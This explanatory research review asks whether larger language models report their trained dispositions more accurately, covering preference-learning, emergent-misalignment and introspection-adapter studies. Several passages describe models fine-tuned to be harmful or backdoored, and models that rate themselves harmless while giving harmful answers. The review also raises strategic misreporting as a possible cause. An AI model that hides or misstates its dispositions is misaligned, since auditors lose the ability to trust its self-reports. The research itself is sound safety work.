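# Do larger language models describe their trained dispositions more accurately?

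## What it means for a model to describe itself accurately, and what counts as scale

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. People can ask a model about itself, such as whether it takes risks, whether it would give in to a pushy user, or how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9. Developers and researchers have begun to use the answers, called self-reports, as evidence in safety testing and in assessments of whether AI systems have any welfare to protect. Self-reports are easy to collect, and they can cover situations that nobody has had the time or the means to test.

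Some experiments find that larger models describe their trained dispositions more accurately, many find no change with size, and a few find a decline. The findings differ partly because researchers use "accurate", "larger" and "worse" in several senses, and a result that holds under one meaning may not hold under another.

### How training puts a behaviour into a model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the network uses to turn input into output. Most of them are set in pretraining, when the developer runs a large body of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) more accurately. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that its models were pretrained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. That much text includes a good deal about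 AI assistants, so a model forms expectations about how they behave before any training specific to itself.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In post-training, developers use it along with reinforcement learning to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Researchers also use fine-tuning to give a model a particular habit, such as choosing the riskier of two options, and then ask the model what it tends to do. The habit is a trained disposition, and a model deliberately given one so that researchers can check its reports is a model organism.

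Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The weights in one layer form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns a correction, the matrix product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. The layer then computes with W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the correction, called an adapter, changes nothing at first, and any later change in behaviour comes from the adapter alone. A researcher can remove the adapter or put a different one on the same model. An introspection adapter, the subject of *Introspection Adapters* (2026), is a small add-on of this general sort, trained to make fine-tuned versions of a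 model state what they learned.

### Dispositions and internal states

A disposition is a tendency that shows across many situations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) borrow the term from personality psychology in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They measure a model's dispositions by giving it more than two thousand realistic dilemmas and counting how often its advice favors each course of action. They use this method because models' self-reports are unreliable. Many models endorse thinking before acting and then recommend the impulsive option.

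An internal state is something present during one computation. To produce a token, the network runs a forward pass, in which numbers flow through its layers once. The intermediate values are called activations, and researchers can read or alter them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a pattern associated with all-capitals text to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The pattern was present only in the forward passes where Lindsey added it.

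In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest that even perfect access to its current activations would not be enough for a model to report how often it abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. No single forward pass contains that rate. It exists only in the weights, as a policy that produces different answers in different contexts. To report it, the model would need stored knowledge about itself or some way to simulate many cases and count the results. Blandfort and Pawar offer this as an interpretation of their results, and they leave open whether access to activations could support broader self-description. Still, it is reason enough to separate evidence that a model can detect its current internal states from evidence that it knows its habits. Detecting injected concepts one time in five, for example, is evidence of the first kind and does not by itself show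 that a model knows its habits.

### Faithfulness, grounding and privileged access

A self-report is faithful to the degree that it matches the model's measured behaviour or state. It is grounded if what it describes causes the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, separate these two properties and reserve "introspection" for reports that have both. Under Lindsey's criterion, a report is grounded if the description would have changed accordingly had the state been different.

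A model has privileged access when it holds information about itself that an outside observer with the same text and records lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) use hunger to explain the idea in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a medical measurement.

One of Lindsey's examples is a self-description that is faithful but neither grounded nor based on privileged access. An assistant describes itself as "a transformer-based language model", the transformer being the standard network design. The statement is true, but the model makes it because it learned to in training, not because it inspected its own design. A model with a different design would say the same thing after training on the same text, so the statement is ungrounded. It also involves no privileged access,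 since anyone who has read the developer's documentation could have written it.

The same fault is harder to spot with trained dispositions. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on risky choices and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The tendency may have caused the description, or the fine-tuning may have changed the choices and the self-description separately. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) calls the second possibility causal bypassing. It gives the example of a person who correctly reports using a mental shortcut because they read in a popular psychology book that most people use it. The difference matters to auditors, who most need accurate self-descriptions in unfamiliar settings. The paper argues that a memorised fact about oneself may be wrong in such settings, while a description based on the tendency itself is more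 likely to match what the model now does.

A report can also be grounded without privileged access. The standard example is a model's report of its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection as a report that accurately describes a state of the model and is causally linked to that state. Under this definition, a model introspects if it writes a sentence, rereads it and correctly judges its own temperature. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that by this standard a patient introspects a fever by reading a thermometer that someone else holds up. They require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could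 use with the same amount of computation or less. The four models they tested did not meet this requirement, because they judged their own temperature no more accurately than a different model shown the same sentence.

Aoki and colleagues use a stricter version that does not compare effort. It requires that the model's internals encode the quantity and that an observer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably recover it. The version that compares effort is probably more useful to an auditor, because it compares the self-report with what the auditor could learn by other means with the same effort.

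Even if a model has privileged access to its own states, the mechanism behind its reports remains an open question. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some threshold. The report would be correct and would be caused by the change it describes, but the rule would involve nothing that deserves to be called self-monitoring. This matters less for accuracy than for philosophy, because a report can be useful even if no self-monitoring produced it.

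### A worked example of faithfulness

Preference-learning experiments offer the clearest way to measure faithfulness numerically. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) began this work in *Self-Interpretability*, and Atkinson and colleagues extended it. Researchers train a model to choose between options such as hotels on behalf of a fictional character with randomly chosen tastes. They then fit a logistic regression to the model's choices to find the attribute weights that best predict them. In a separate conversation, where the model cannot see those choices, they ask how heavily it weighs each attribute.

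Suppose the results for one invented character are these.

| Attribute | Weight revealed by choices | Model's report | Common-sense report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from city centre | 80 | 50 | −20 |
| Room size | −40 | −30 | 30 |
| Guest rating | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Noise | 0 | 10 | −40 |
| Age of building | −60 | −40 | −10 |

Faithfulness is the correlation between the revealed weights and the reported ones. Each column here averages zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. For the model's report, that gives 7,800 / √(12,000 × 5,200), or about 0.99. The common-sense report, a sensible guess about hotel guests in general, gives −1,400 / √(12,000 × 4,600), or about −0.19. The experimenters draw the tastes at random so that nobody could use common sense to guess, for example, that this customer likes small rooms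 far from town.

The correlation of 0.99 slightly overstates the report's accuracy. The report shrinks most of the weights by about a third and wrongly includes a slight preference for noise, but neither error lowers the correlation much. A report that divided every weight by ten would score a perfect 1. Because correlation measures only whether the pattern matches, Blandfort and Pawar, who correlate predicted with measured rates of behaviour, also record the average error and its direction. With only five attributes, the correlations for random reports would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. One character is therefore weak evidence, and Atkinson and colleagues average over 32 or 100.

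Common sense can also raise the score. A model with no preference training chooses hotels and describes how it weighs their attributes as most people would, so its choices and descriptions agree. Atkinson and colleagues found such agreement in models without this training above the smallest size, and it was stronger in the larger ones. Faithfulness that rises with size may therefore show only that larger models apply the same conventional taste more consistently to both tasks.

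### What counts as scale

Scale is most cleanly defined as the number of parameters within one family, meaning models that a single developer built to a common design and released in several sizes. Scale has that meaning here unless otherwise noted. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters and estimates, within each family, how much a measure changes each time the parameter count doubles.

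Other studies compare release tiers, testing small and mid-sized models against the flagship models of the time. Blandfort and Pawar compare six smaller models with three frontier models from different laboratories (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Tier comparisons include the systems people care about most, but not every laboratory publishes parameter counts, and the models differ in nearly everything besides size.

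Scale can also mean capability as measured by benchmarks, and models of different sizes can be similarly capable. In the Qwen Team's own tests, the pretrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters performs about as well as the previous generation's model with 32 billion. These two models would count as equal in a study that ranks models by benchmark score, but not in one that ranks them by parameter count.

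If a large model from one company outperforms a small model from another, either size or post-training could be responsible, because post-training has a large effect on what a model will say about itself. Lindsey tested this effect unusually directly, using variants of the Claude models that had the same pretrained base but post-training meant to avoid refusals. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their variants did better.

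Comparing models within one family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Qwen Team put its flagship models through four stages of post-training, but trained the versions from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters mostly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model may well inherit its teacher's way of talking about itself, whether or not it is accurate. Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 on random preferences and saw faithful reports begin to recover only at 32 billion parameters. That was the one size in their set that Qwen did not distil, which makes it hard to separate the effect of scale from that of distillation.

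### What counts as a decline

Suppose a small model's choices correlate with its training target at 0.70, and its reports correlate with its choices at 0.50. The answers of an outside predictor, such as another model asked the same questions about it, correlate with its choices at 0.30. In a larger model of the same family, the three correlations are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.55.

The larger model has higher raw accuracy, 0.55 against 0.50. But the gap between what the model has learned and what it reports has doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, because it has learned much more and can describe only slightly more of it. Its advantage over the outside predictor has fallen from 0.20 to zero, so asking this model in particular no longer helps. One could truthfully report these results as an improvement or a decline. The gap is the most useful figure for someone worried about hidden behaviour, and the advantage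 is the most useful for someone deciding whether to use self-reports at all.

The choice of outside predictor also matters. A demanding one is the generic-subject control, which replaces "you" in the question with capable AI agents in general. If the answer to that question predicts a model's behaviour as well as the model's answer about itself does, asking about the model specifically has added no predictive information.

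In *Introspection Adapters*, models without the adapter state their trained behaviours less than 10% of the time at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Because the rate is already so low, these results cannot rule out a decline with size. They do show that increasing size alone did not produce the ability over that range.

Researchers have three rival explanations for inaccurate self-reports. The model may rely on priors, answering from what it learned about AI assistants in general, regardless of the effects of its own training. It may confabulate, composing a plausible account of itself with no access to the facts and no intent to deceive. Or it may misreport strategically, giving a false answer to serve an aim even though it has the correct information.

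All three apply whether accuracy falls with scale or just fails to rise. A larger model might have better information about itself but also stronger expectations about what an assistant is like, or more skill at producing the answer that suits it, and the two changes could cancel out. Accuracy would then stay flat across model sizes, just as it would if no model in the family had the information.

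## Experiments that train in a disposition and then ask about it

The surest way to check a model's self-report is to know the right answer beforehand. Experimenters therefore train a habit into a model using only examples of the behaviour, with no description of it, and then ask the model about itself. Betley, Bao and colleagues popularised this design in 2025 with *Tell Me About Yourself*. According to Plunkett and colleagues, models fine-tuned in that work to seek or avoid risk could report the new tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt revealed it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats another example, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

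*Introspection Adapters* cites the same work as a sign that introspective ability grows with model size, although its own models scored under 10% at every size without an adapter. Part of the disagreement arises because some habits are much easier to describe than others.

### One direction can carry a habit and its description

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained models in three settings taken from Betley and colleagues. In the first, the model learns to prefer a gamble, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to a smaller certain reward. In the second, it learns to write code with security holes. In the third, a game called Make Me Say, it learns to steer a conversation until the other person says a secret word, such as "ring", without ever using the word itself.

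Bozoukov and colleagues then shrank the adapter to the minimum, rank 1 in a single layer. With r = 1 the matrix B is a single column, so the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output. They also replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the experimenter adds to the activations whatever the prompt. The table gives the share of answers they counted as self-aware.

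| Setting | Model | Adapter on all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Steering vector extracted from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The 9-billion-parameter model already has a perfect score on the risk task, so a larger model could not score higher. The bigger models' lower scores come from other tasks, and a covert word game is probably harder to describe than a taste for gambling. The table is therefore not evidence that accuracy declines with size.

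*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning often amounts to adding a constant steering vector, which pushes the model towards a general concept. A push towards risk makes the model more likely both to choose the gamble when offered two options and to use the word "risky" when asked to describe itself. The *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* found that steering worked at roughly the same layers for both kinds of question, and suggests that there may be no separate awareness mechanism.

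A report that arises this way is accurate and comes from the training. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that causal bypassing remains possible. The vector also doesn't give the model general knowledge of itself. Bozoukov and colleagues trained a model separately on risk and on insecure code, and the two sets of vectors were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers steered with the risk vectors and asked about code, only 18 to 22% of answers counted as self-aware.

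### Random preferences as a harder test

Plunkett and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, using combinations of preferences that have no familiar name, unlike a trait such as "risky". For example, someone might mildly dislike high ceilings, strongly want a quiet street and be indifferent to floor space.

The experimenters invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option has five attributes, and each character has a weight for each attribute, drawn at random between −100 and +100. The character always picks the option with the higher weighted total. The experimenters trained both models on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, without ever showing them the weights.

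The experimenters then gave the models new pairs of options and inferred from the choices which weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider further decisions and state only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They averaged ten such answers per character to get the self-report.

The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 in GPT-4o and 0.87 in GPT-4o mini. The models' reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. As a control, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which had no preference training, the same questions and compared their answers with the trained models' choices. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense the models already had before the training explains almost none of the result.

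Both models could partly describe what they had learned, and GPT-4o mini did about as well as GPT-4o. The 95% intervals for their report scores, 0.47 to 0.62 and 0.42 to 0.59, largely overlap. The gap between learning and reporting was slightly smaller for GPT-4o (0.30) than for mini (0.37), but that difference is also too small to mean much. OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count, so this is a comparison of release tiers, not known sizes.

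### Five sizes of Qwen3

Atkinson and colleagues applied the design to open models of known size. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same 100 characters, using rank-8 adapters on every layer, and scored all five on the same 32 characters. All five models reached a decision performance of about 0.9, meaning that their choices closely followed the intended preferences. This makes the comparison a good test, because differences in self-report cannot come from some models having failed to learn the behaviour.

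Before preference training, the larger models' reports agreed with their choices more than the smaller models' did, thanks to common sense. Training disrupted this agreement because the models' choices shifted to the random preferences while their reports did not. Only the 32B model's agreement began to recover towards its starting level, and by then its reports had begun to match preferences that it could not have guessed from common sense.

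The 4B and 8B models finished with negative faithfulness, so the weights they reported tended to be the opposite of those their choices implied. Atkinson and colleagues say they cannot explain this. One possible explanation is that the models relied on a prior, but a prior about ordinary taste should be unrelated to random preferences rather than opposed to them.

To study the recovery more closely, they searched for a better training recipe at 32B. They tried 15 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. The model trained with this recipe had a decision performance of 0.82 and a faithfulness of 0.25 after 1,000 steps. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, still without any training in self-report.

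The figure of 0.83 is a poor guide to the effect of size, because Atkinson and colleagues chose the recipe partly for its faithful reports and did no such search for the smaller models. The original sweep is the fairer comparison, and it shows a visible but much smaller advantage for the 32B model.

The two checkpoints also show that the result depends heavily on when training stops. Testing the model only at step 1,000 would have suggested that it could barely describe its own preferences. Smaller models might also recover with longer training or a better training method, although the sweep shows no sign of this.

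In all these tests, Qwen3's reasoning mode was off, so the model had to answer at once. When Atkinson and colleagues switched it on for testing, the 32B model's faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training instead of collapsing early. The model may have been able to use its new preferences in a report earlier than its instant answers suggested. Or it may have used the written reasoning to consider what it would choose and estimate the weights from those choices, which would be closer to self-observation. This single run does not distinguish between the two explanations.

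A second sweep covered two models from Google's Gemma 4 family, E4B and 31B. Across 15 sampled configurations, only runs of the 31B model combined a decision performance of at least 0.9 with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. Every other run that learned the choices well scored 0.3 or less on faithfulness. This makes it less likely that the Qwen3 result was specific to that family. That was a concern because the 32B model was the only Qwen3 model in the set that Qwen had not distilled.

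But some 31B runs also ended with low faithfulness. Gemma did not repeat the delay seen in Qwen3: faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low. So in these experiments, a model of around 30 billion parameters can report its preferences accurately, but whether it does depends on the training recipe.

### Where the preference is stored

The 14B model did not report faithfully in the sweep, but it was capable of doing so. Atkinson and colleagues retrained it with adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers and froze the rest. The model still learned to choose well, with a decision performance of at least 0.75, and its reports became markedly more faithful than when training could also change later layers.

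A smaller adapter has fewer parameters to train, and that alone might have helped. To test this, the researchers ran the reverse experiment, freezing the early layers and training the later ones. Faithfulness was zero or below in every version, so the position of the trainable layers mattered, and their number alone did not explain the effect.

The tuned 32B model is consistent with this pattern. When Atkinson and colleagues removed its adapter layer by layer, the faithful checkpoint responded 5 or 6 layers earlier than the unfaithful one. They hypothesize that a model already has some mechanism for putting preferences into words, and that this mechanism can only use information present early enough in the network. On this account, a preference stored in late layers could still affect a choice between A and B, but would arrive too late to affect a description.

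This is probably the paper's most important result on the question of scale. The 14B model could not report its preferences after ordinary training, but it could when training had to store them in earlier layers. The obstacle at that size was therefore at least partly where the preferences were stored. Depth may also matter more than parameter count. Qwen3 32B has 64 layers, while the 14B model has 40 and the 4B and 8B models each have 36.

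Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether faithful reports are grounded, meaning that the same thing inside the model drives both the choice and the description. They froze the early and late 32B checkpoints and trained a small extra adapter on each for one new character at a time. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late checkpoint reported faithfully.

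They compared the two tasks with attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each component contributes to an output. The method increases the adapter's strength from zero to full in steps and uses gradients to divide the resulting change in the model's predictions among the adapter's components. They did this once for choosing and once for reporting, which gave two long lists of scores. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which they call attribution similarity, is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

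The average was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In faithful models, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reporting and choosing. In unfaithful models, it mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for choosing. Because attribution scores are only estimates, the researchers also switched on just the components most important for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

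This is good evidence that faithful reports in this setting share a cause with the behaviour, but the measure cannot establish this for a single model. The faithful scores have a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they are roughly normal, about one faithful model in six would score below the unfaithful average. All the faithful models also use one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones another, so the comparison is partly between checkpoints. When Atkinson and colleagues examined 100 characters on the early checkpoint alone, attribution similarity correlated with faithfulness at only about 0.2, and the interval barely excluded zero.

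### Harmful models that rate themselves

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) examines whether models can report that they have become harmful. It relies on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to undo the effects by fine-tuning again on correct answers or secure code. None of the training examples involved self-assessment.

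To measure harm, they gave each version 320 provocative prompts, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. They also asked each model to assess itself in four formats: a choice between two labels, a number, an agreement scale, and an unrelated question that the model should answer in one language if it is harmless and another if it is harmful. All scores run from 0 to 1. The original models scored 0.07 or 0.08 on harm and rated their own harmfulness between 0 and 0.06.

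| Model | Training data | Measured harm, before → after repair | Self-rated harm, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong trivia | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Wrong trivia | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Insecure code | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.31 |
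| GPT-4.1 nano | Insecure code | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.27 → 0.31 |

Across all 15 versions (three original, six misaligned and six repaired), measured and self-rated harm have a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues take this as evidence that self-reports can be used for monitoring alongside behavioural tests. Some of the correlation comes from the three original models, which score near zero on both measures. Recalculating from the published averages gives about 0.66 without the original models and about 0.41 for the six repaired models alone, though six models are too few for a reliable figure.

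An auditor would most want to judge the repaired models correctly, and the accuracy of their self-ratings differs by model size. After trivia training and repair, the full model's measured harm and self-rated harm both fell steeply. In mini and nano, the self-ratings recovered but most of the harm remained. Nano's answers suggested it had largely returned to normal, although its measured harm had fallen by less than a fifth. The pattern is less consistent for insecure code, where mini became much less harmful after repair but rated itself slightly more harmful.

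Several features of the experiment make it hard to conclude that larger models describe their trained dispositions more accurately. For example, Nano's learning-rate multiplier was 0.1, against 2 for the other two models, so its results reflect that difference as well as its size.

The harm score also records only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten will give at least one in a set of ten about 65% of the time, so it might fairly describe itself as mostly harmless and still receive a high harm score. This scoring rule could explain some of the apparent overconfidence of mini and nano, since their repair may have made harmful answers rarer without eliminating them.

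The self-ratings also depend on the format. Trivia-trained models looked strongly misaligned when they chose between two labels and least misaligned when they gave a number. For the misaligned trivia models, the standard deviation of self-rated harm was 0.03 in the full model, 0.23 in mini and 0.31 in nano. The full model's greater consistency is a small point in favour of size, but nano's average covers widely varying ratings.

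Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection. A model that has adopted a villain's character can call itself a villain because villains in its pretraining text do so. The finding is more interesting because self-ratings fell after the repair stage, which trained the models on correct trivia, but a change of character could explain that too.

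### The same size with opposite self-reports

If harmful models describe themselves correctly because they have adopted a harmful character, they should do so whenever they behave harmfully. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of bad material, using the same training recipe each time. They then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

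Versions trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice picked the misaligned system 96 to 100% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the aligned system every time. Yet in ten attempts, the security version gave harmful answers to 97% of prompts, the legal version to 92% and the insecure-code version to 65%. The versions that picked the misaligned system gave harmful answers to 87 to 93%.

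A second test found the same split. Weckauff and colleagues showed each version one of its own answers next to an opposite one and asked which it was more likely to have written. The financial-advice version correctly picked its very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code version correctly picked its harmless answers 97% of the time but its very harmful ones only 14% of the time, far worse than guessing, because it usually chose the harmless answer whether or not it had written it.

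So the accuracy of self-reports can range from nearly perfect to completely wrong among models of the same size, depending on the training data. An initial check with Llama 3.1 70B produced the same two groups, but less extreme. One group chose the misaligned description at rates of 95%, 81% and 76%, and the other chose the aligned one at rates of 99%, 90% and 86%. The problem therefore persisted in a model with more than twice the parameters, though the models come from different families, so this is not a clean comparison of sizes.

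The insecure-code result need not contradict Betley and colleagues, whose model could say that its code was insecure, because the questions differed. A model may be able to describe the narrow habit in its training examples and still fail to report the broad misalignment that resulted from training on them. Reports of the broad misalignment matter more for safety, because the developer can already read the training data.

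Steering experiments offer one reason why a model's behaviour and its description of itself can differ. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then measured their answers to personality questionnaires and their play in two gambling tasks. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the gambling in none. Vectors built from the model's own gambling choices shifted the gambling in all 16 tests, but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

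This seems to conflict with the finding that a single vector can produce both a risky habit and its description. The questions probably explain part of the difference. Bozoukov and colleagues asked directly whether the model preferred risk or safety, which is very close to the content of the training examples. Kocielnik and colleagues used general questionnaires and tasks with no training in common. Their models were all about the same size, so their results don't show whether the two directions are closer together in larger models.

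In some experiments, the training interferes with the model's answer about its disposition. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes for which the model listed none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked which ingredients it avoided, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

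This can't be read simply as lost self-knowledge, because a model has to produce the word "garlic" to say that it avoids garlic, and the training had made that word unlikely. The model also became less likely to mention the five ingredients in other people's cooking. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in the same dishes, the share of answers with at least one of the ingredients fell from 93% to 36% after supervised fine-tuning and 14% after reinforcement learning.

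### Habits that appear only under a trigger

Many of the behaviours that worry auditors most are conditional. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of characters or a particular topic. Betley and colleagues had reported some success in getting models to say that they had a backdoor. The *Interim Research Report* failed to reproduce this with Gemma 3 12B. In a version that followed the original training set-up, the untrained model said it had a backdoor as often as the backdoored models did.

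The report suggests that the original result may have been due to chance, or that Gemma 3 may be too small to show the effect. Telling which is right requires repeating the experiment on larger models of the same family, where the effect should appear if size is the explanation. Few other failures in this literature lead directly to a prediction about scale.

Other small and mid-sized models do no better. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained Qwen3 14B to misbehave in narrow circumstances, for instance by adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. This model also began giving dangerous advice on other sea-related topics. Without extra training in reporting, it and two others with similarly broad misbehaviour gave no correct report in 500 answers each. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), models asked to name their own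 trigger after ordinary fine-tuning scored at most 0.008 on a scale where 1 is full awareness.

If training pushes a model towards risk in every context, the same push will affect its answers to questions about risk. This helps to explain why conditional habits are harder to report, since a question that leaves out the trigger may never start the relevant computation. Wang and colleagues found that an unconditional steering vector is enough to install a backdoor, so the explanation cannot be quite that simple. But the model still has to name the condition as well as the behaviour, and the experiments provide little evidence that untrained models can do this.

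### What a few sizes can show about a trend

Plunkett and colleagues tested two models, Vaugrante and colleagues three, and Atkinson and colleagues five sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma 4. If size had no effect, scores would still rise with size half the time for two models, one time in six for three, and one time in 120 for five. But the five Qwen3 scores do not rise steadily. Two fall below zero and only the largest model recovers, so the case for improvement depends on that one result, with some support from Gemma.

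Testing more characters gives a more precise estimate for each trained model but doesn't add trained models to the comparison. The Qwen3 sweep had one training run per size, all with the same random seed. Its error bands therefore show variation across characters within one trained model, not how much the result would change if the same model were trained again. The Gemma runs suggest it could change a great deal, because faithfulness at 31B was above 0.8 under some settings and 0.3 or lower under others.

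The GPT-4.1 results have the same weakness. Across the five versions of each model, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harm is about 0.82 for the full model, 0.60 for mini and 0.70 for nano. The largest model has the highest correlation, but nano, the smallest, scores higher than mini, so the correlation doesn't rise steadily with size. With only five versions, even 0.82 is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

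Size may still matter. In two families of open models, a large model can learn random preferences and report them accurately, and no fully trained smaller model in the same family has yet matched it. The Qwen3 data would fit a threshold somewhere between 14 and 32 billion parameters, but also an effect of depth, distillation or where training happens to store a preference. Separating these explanations would take several runs and the same search for a good training recipe at each size, plus more models on both sides of the apparent threshold.

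## Training models to report what they have learned

Most of the experiments so far used models that had not been trained to describe themselves. In the preference-learning experiments, though, training a model to report some of its choices correctly also made it more accurate about others. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues took this idea much further and found that an introspection adapter works much better in larger models.

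### How to build an introspection adapter

Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of a base model M, which was Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments, and gave each copy a known behaviour. They used 682 behaviours in eight categories. One copy brings up tidal pools whatever the topic, another introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another downplays fire risks. For most categories, they instructed M to act in the chosen way, used a second model to discard answers that did not show the behaviour, and fine-tuned a copy of M on the rest.

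Each copy, written M ⊕ Δᵢ, is the model M with an attached adapter Δᵢ that gives it behaviour i. The researchers pair each copy with questions about itself, such as whether it does anything unusual on certain kinds of prompt, and correct first-person answers.

They then train a single new adapter, A, on all the copies together. At each step they draw a few copies, keep M and Δᵢ frozen, and adjust only A to reduce this loss:

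L(A) = −E[log pᵢ(y | x)]

Here x is a question, y is the correct description, and pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that the combined model M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A assigns to it. E is the average over copies and questions. A correct description with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0, so the least likely correct descriptions influence training the most.

A is identical for every copy and most of the questions are general, so the combined model has to use whatever Δᵢ has changed in order to answer correctly.

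An adapter trained only this way often hallucinates, confidently naming a behaviour the model does not have. To reduce this, Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They kept 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage, collected the adapter's reports on the model copies with those behaviours, and had a judge model score each report from 1 to 10. The preferred report in a pair had to score at least 7, and at least 2 points more than the other. They also added true descriptions as top-scoring answers and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as bottom-scoring ones.

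For a preferred report y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the standard DPO loss is

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

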